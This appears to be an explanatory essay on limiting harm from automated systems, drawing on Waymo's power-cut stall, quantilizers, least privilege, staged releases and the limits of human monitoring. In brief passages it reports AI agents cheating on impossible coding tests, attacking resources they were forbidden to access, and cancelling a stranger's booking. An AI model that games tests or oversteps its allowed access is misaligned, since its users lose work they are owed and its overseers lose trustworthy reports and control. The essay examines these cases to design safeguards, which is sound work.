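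A queue like this can form suddenly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 600 requests an hour. At 500 requests an hour, the cars barely wait. At 800 an hour, 200 cars are waiting after one hour, and the last of them must wait 20 minutes. A waiting car also blocks traffic, including other robotaxis. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if their procedures treat each car separately.

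The stalled robotaxis disrupted emergency services as well as traffic. One ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Robotaxis also got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent long periods on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA also says that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, gives a Bay Area fleet of a little more than 800. The larger figure may include repeated stalls by the same cars.

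Outside evidence supports Waymo's explanation but suggests that it is incomplete. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the incident did not look like a fault in the cars' software, and called it an "operational management failure". That puts more responsibility on the company than its own account does, which emphasises the scale of the power cut. Waymo told reporters at 4 p.m. that it was still running, and paused the service at 6 p.m. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that by then the mayor had texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine.

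At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how many remote staff it had for each car or how long the cars had blocked traffic. Without the staffing figure, outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo had too few staff or whether an extraordinary evening overwhelmed a sensible number. Waymo says it adopted the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and that the checks had worked in smaller power cuts. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

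### Few harms is not the same as no surprises

The stalled cars hardly affect Waymo's crash record, because stopping at a junction is not a crash. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found other problems of this sort, such as disruption to emergency services and close calls with cyclists. A system can therefore cause much less harm than the people it replaces and still act in ways its designers did not expect.

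Predictable behaviour can also be harmful. Human drivers kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, and few of these deaths would surprise a road engineer. Designers who cared only about avoiding surprises would prefer this familiar danger to a smaller but less predictable one.

Aviation and Waymo are good evidence that harm can become rare, but weaker evidence against the argument's conclusion, which is about unforeseen acts of any kind. Still, most people care mainly about the harm, and designers can reduce it without predicting every act. The remedies below limit the goal, the access or the connections, or make the results easier to repair.

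### Narrower goals

A system usually does less damage if it doesn't pursue its goal to the limit. In the earlier example with 12 units of a resource, a system that stopped after moving two units did a tenth of the damage of one that kept going.

Jessica Taylor worked out a more general method in "Quantilizers" (2016). Designers start with the actions a person might ordinarily take and how likely each one is. The system ranks these by how well they serve the goal, then picks at random from the top 1%. This makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it was for the person. If a person would take a disastrous action once in a million tries, the system will take one at most once in 10,000 tries, even if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%.

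This limit holds even if nobody has listed the possible disasters, but it means the system doesn't reliably choose the best action. The limit weakens over a long task if the system makes a fresh choice at each step, because the risk can multiply each time. Designers also need a good description of what people ordinarily do, which they may not have for a new kind of work.

One simple measure is to state what the system must not do. In Anthropic's reruns of one incident, a banner forbidding access cut a model's attacks by about two-thirds. A precise exclusion barely limits an agent's useful work, but a broad one such as "do not affect other people" would stop it from booking anything. Exclusions also cover only the actions somebody thought to rule out.

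Letting an agent report failure is useful because it doesn't require such a list. GPT-5's cheating on impossible programming tasks fell from 54% to 9% when it could end the run and call for a human. But an agent that is allowed to give up will sometimes do so too soon. The agent described earlier has a 4% chance of finishing at each attempt, a 5% chance of stopping safely and a 1% chance of going outside its limits. It finishes 40% of its tasks and goes outside its limits in 10%. If its designers double its chance of stopping safely to 10% per attempt, both figures fall by a third, to 27% and 6.7%. They would lose less finished work for the same gain in safety if the agent gave up more readily on impossible tasks than on possible ones.

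Someone also has to receive the reports. Waymo's cars were allowed to request help on 20 December, but the system failed because too many of them did so at once.

### Less access

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and user should have only the access needed for the job. Designers can also apply this principle to time. A password that works for one hour a week is usable only 0.6% of the time, so an agent that comes across it will usually be unable to use it.

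Simon Biggs, Damon Lee and Gernot Heiser estimated the benefit of limiting access in a 2018 paper on operating systems. They compared Linux, where a large part of the system has full access to the machine, with a design that separates the parts and gives each only the access it needs. They judged that the separated design would have eliminated 40% of the critical Linux flaws they examined and made almost all the rest less than critical. They did not test these judgements in practice, and Heiser leads work on a system of the separated kind. The method is still sensible, because they considered what each flaw would have let an attacker reach.

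Restrictions can slow down repairs in an emergency. In October 2021 a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet for about six hours. Engineers could not log in remotely, and when they arrived in person, the measures that keep intruders out delayed them. Facebook said afterwards that the extra security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. With an AI agent the delays are more routine, because it will keep stopping to ask for access that its owner forgot to give it.

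That tempts people to grant too much access at the start. In 2011 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues examined 940 Android apps and found that about a third requested permissions they didn't need. In a later study, only 17% of users paid attention to the permission screen when they installed an app. Least privilege also can't limit access that nobody knows exists, such as access through the flaw in the Medicare portal.

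### Fewer or slower connections

Removing a connection stops anything from spreading through it, but it also blocks useful traffic. Slowing the connection is often better, because people get time to react and the useful traffic still arrives.

In April 2020, WhatsApp began letting users pass on a message that had already been forwarded many times to only one chat at a time. The company later reported a 70% drop in the number of such messages, though the limit must also have held back some useful ones. Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues had studied WhatsApp's earlier limits in 2019 and found that they could delay a message considerably but could not stop a very popular one from spreading through public groups.

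Engineers do something similar when they send a change to a few machines before the rest. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that already had it needed repairs. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of those computers and waited, the fault would have crashed about 85,000. The company adopted staged releases afterwards. With a staged release, the other 99% wait longer for protection, which matters when the update is meant to stop a new attack. Staged releases also miss any fault that takes longer to appear than the wait between stages.

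Limits on a connection can cause the trouble they are supposed to prevent. At the start of 2016, China's stock markets introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if an index of leading shares moved by 5% and closed the market for the day if it moved by 7%. When the index neared a limit, traders had a reason to sell before trading stopped, and their selling pushed it closer. The rule closed the markets twice in its first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading. Regulators then suspended it.

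### Actions that can be undone

Bird's agent cancelled a stranger's place and then couldn't restore it. If the booking system had held each cancelled place for an hour, the cancellation would have been a brief nuisance, even if nobody had foreseen that an agent might do it.

Programmers often make deletion reversible by marking data as deleted and erasing it only after, say, 30 days. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes something once in 1,000 runs, and the data's owner notices in time and restores it in 95% of cases. Permanent loss then occurs once in 20,000 runs. The improvement depends on somebody noticing, so it is smallest for data that people rarely look at.

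Some actions can't be undone, such as leaking a medical record that someone then reads. A delay long enough to catch mistakes would make an ambulance dispatcher useless. Keeping old copies of data also takes up storage and can conflict with a customer's right to have data erased.

People may also rely on a recovery method that doesn't work, so an owner can't know that an action is reversible until somebody has tried reversing it. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which stores programmers' code, deleted the company's main database by mistake while trying to fix another problem. GitLab then found that none of its five methods of backing up or copying data was working reliably. It recovered most of the data only because an engineer happened to have made a copy about six hours earlier.

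### Simpler design

Cutting a system from 20 parts to 10 reduces the number of groups of parts that might fail together by more than 99.9%, from over a million to 1,013.

In the 1970s Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, argued that plants should hold smaller amounts of dangerous material instead of adding more equipment to contain it. He summed this up as "What you don't have, can't leak." In 1984 tonnes of a poisonous chemical escaped from a storage tank at Bhopal in India and killed thousands of people. Afterwards, DuPont changed one of its American plants to make the same chemical and use it up at once, so it no longer needed to store large amounts.

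The change removes one danger but couples the stages more tightly, because a plant with no store between two stages has to stop the second as soon as the first fails. Designers have to decide which danger is worse. For a gas that can kill a town's residents, storing it is fairly clearly the worse danger.

The main drawback of simpler software is that it is less flexible. A short program that requests a place in a pilates class every Monday could never have removed anyone from a waiting list, but it also couldn't have answered Bird's question about moving up. People can't check in advance every action of a system that handles requests nobody planned for.

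### The person watching

When designers have no other remedy, they often assign a person to watch the system. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why this is a weak defence. She was writing about factories, power stations and aircraft.

Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. One of these tasks is noticing when the automatic system goes wrong. But even a motivated person can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happens. An alarm can help, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.

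The operator's other task is to take over from the computer. An operator who rarely runs the process by hand gets worse at it, and has to start without knowing what the process has been doing. Operators usually take over when conditions are abnormal, so they need more skill than usual, despite having had less practice. If the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than people, using more information in less time, a person can't check those decisions as it makes them.

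In 2009 the speed sensors of an Air France airliner iced over above the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control, and the computers dropped the protection that normally stops a pilot from pulling the nose too high. One of the pilots pulled it too high, and the crew never realised that the wings had stopped providing enough lift. All 228 people on board died.

Later experiments support some of Bainbridge's claims more than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots were a little rusty at handling the controls but mostly did it well. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and recognising failed instruments, so their ability to think ahead had declined most.

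In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues measured how well people watch for rare events by asking them to search images for a particular object. People missed the object 7% of the time when half the images contained it, and 30% of the time when only 1% did. In 1,000 images, that means 35 misses out of 500 objects in the first case and three out of ten in the second. If each object represents a failure, fewer failures got through when they were rare, but the person watching caught a smaller share of them.

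Waymo's remote staff didn't need to watch for rare events, because the cars sent them requests for help, but there were too few staff to answer when many requests came at once. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. These backup staff would have little to do on most days and would need regular practice to be useful in an emergency. Bainbridge had similarly concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.
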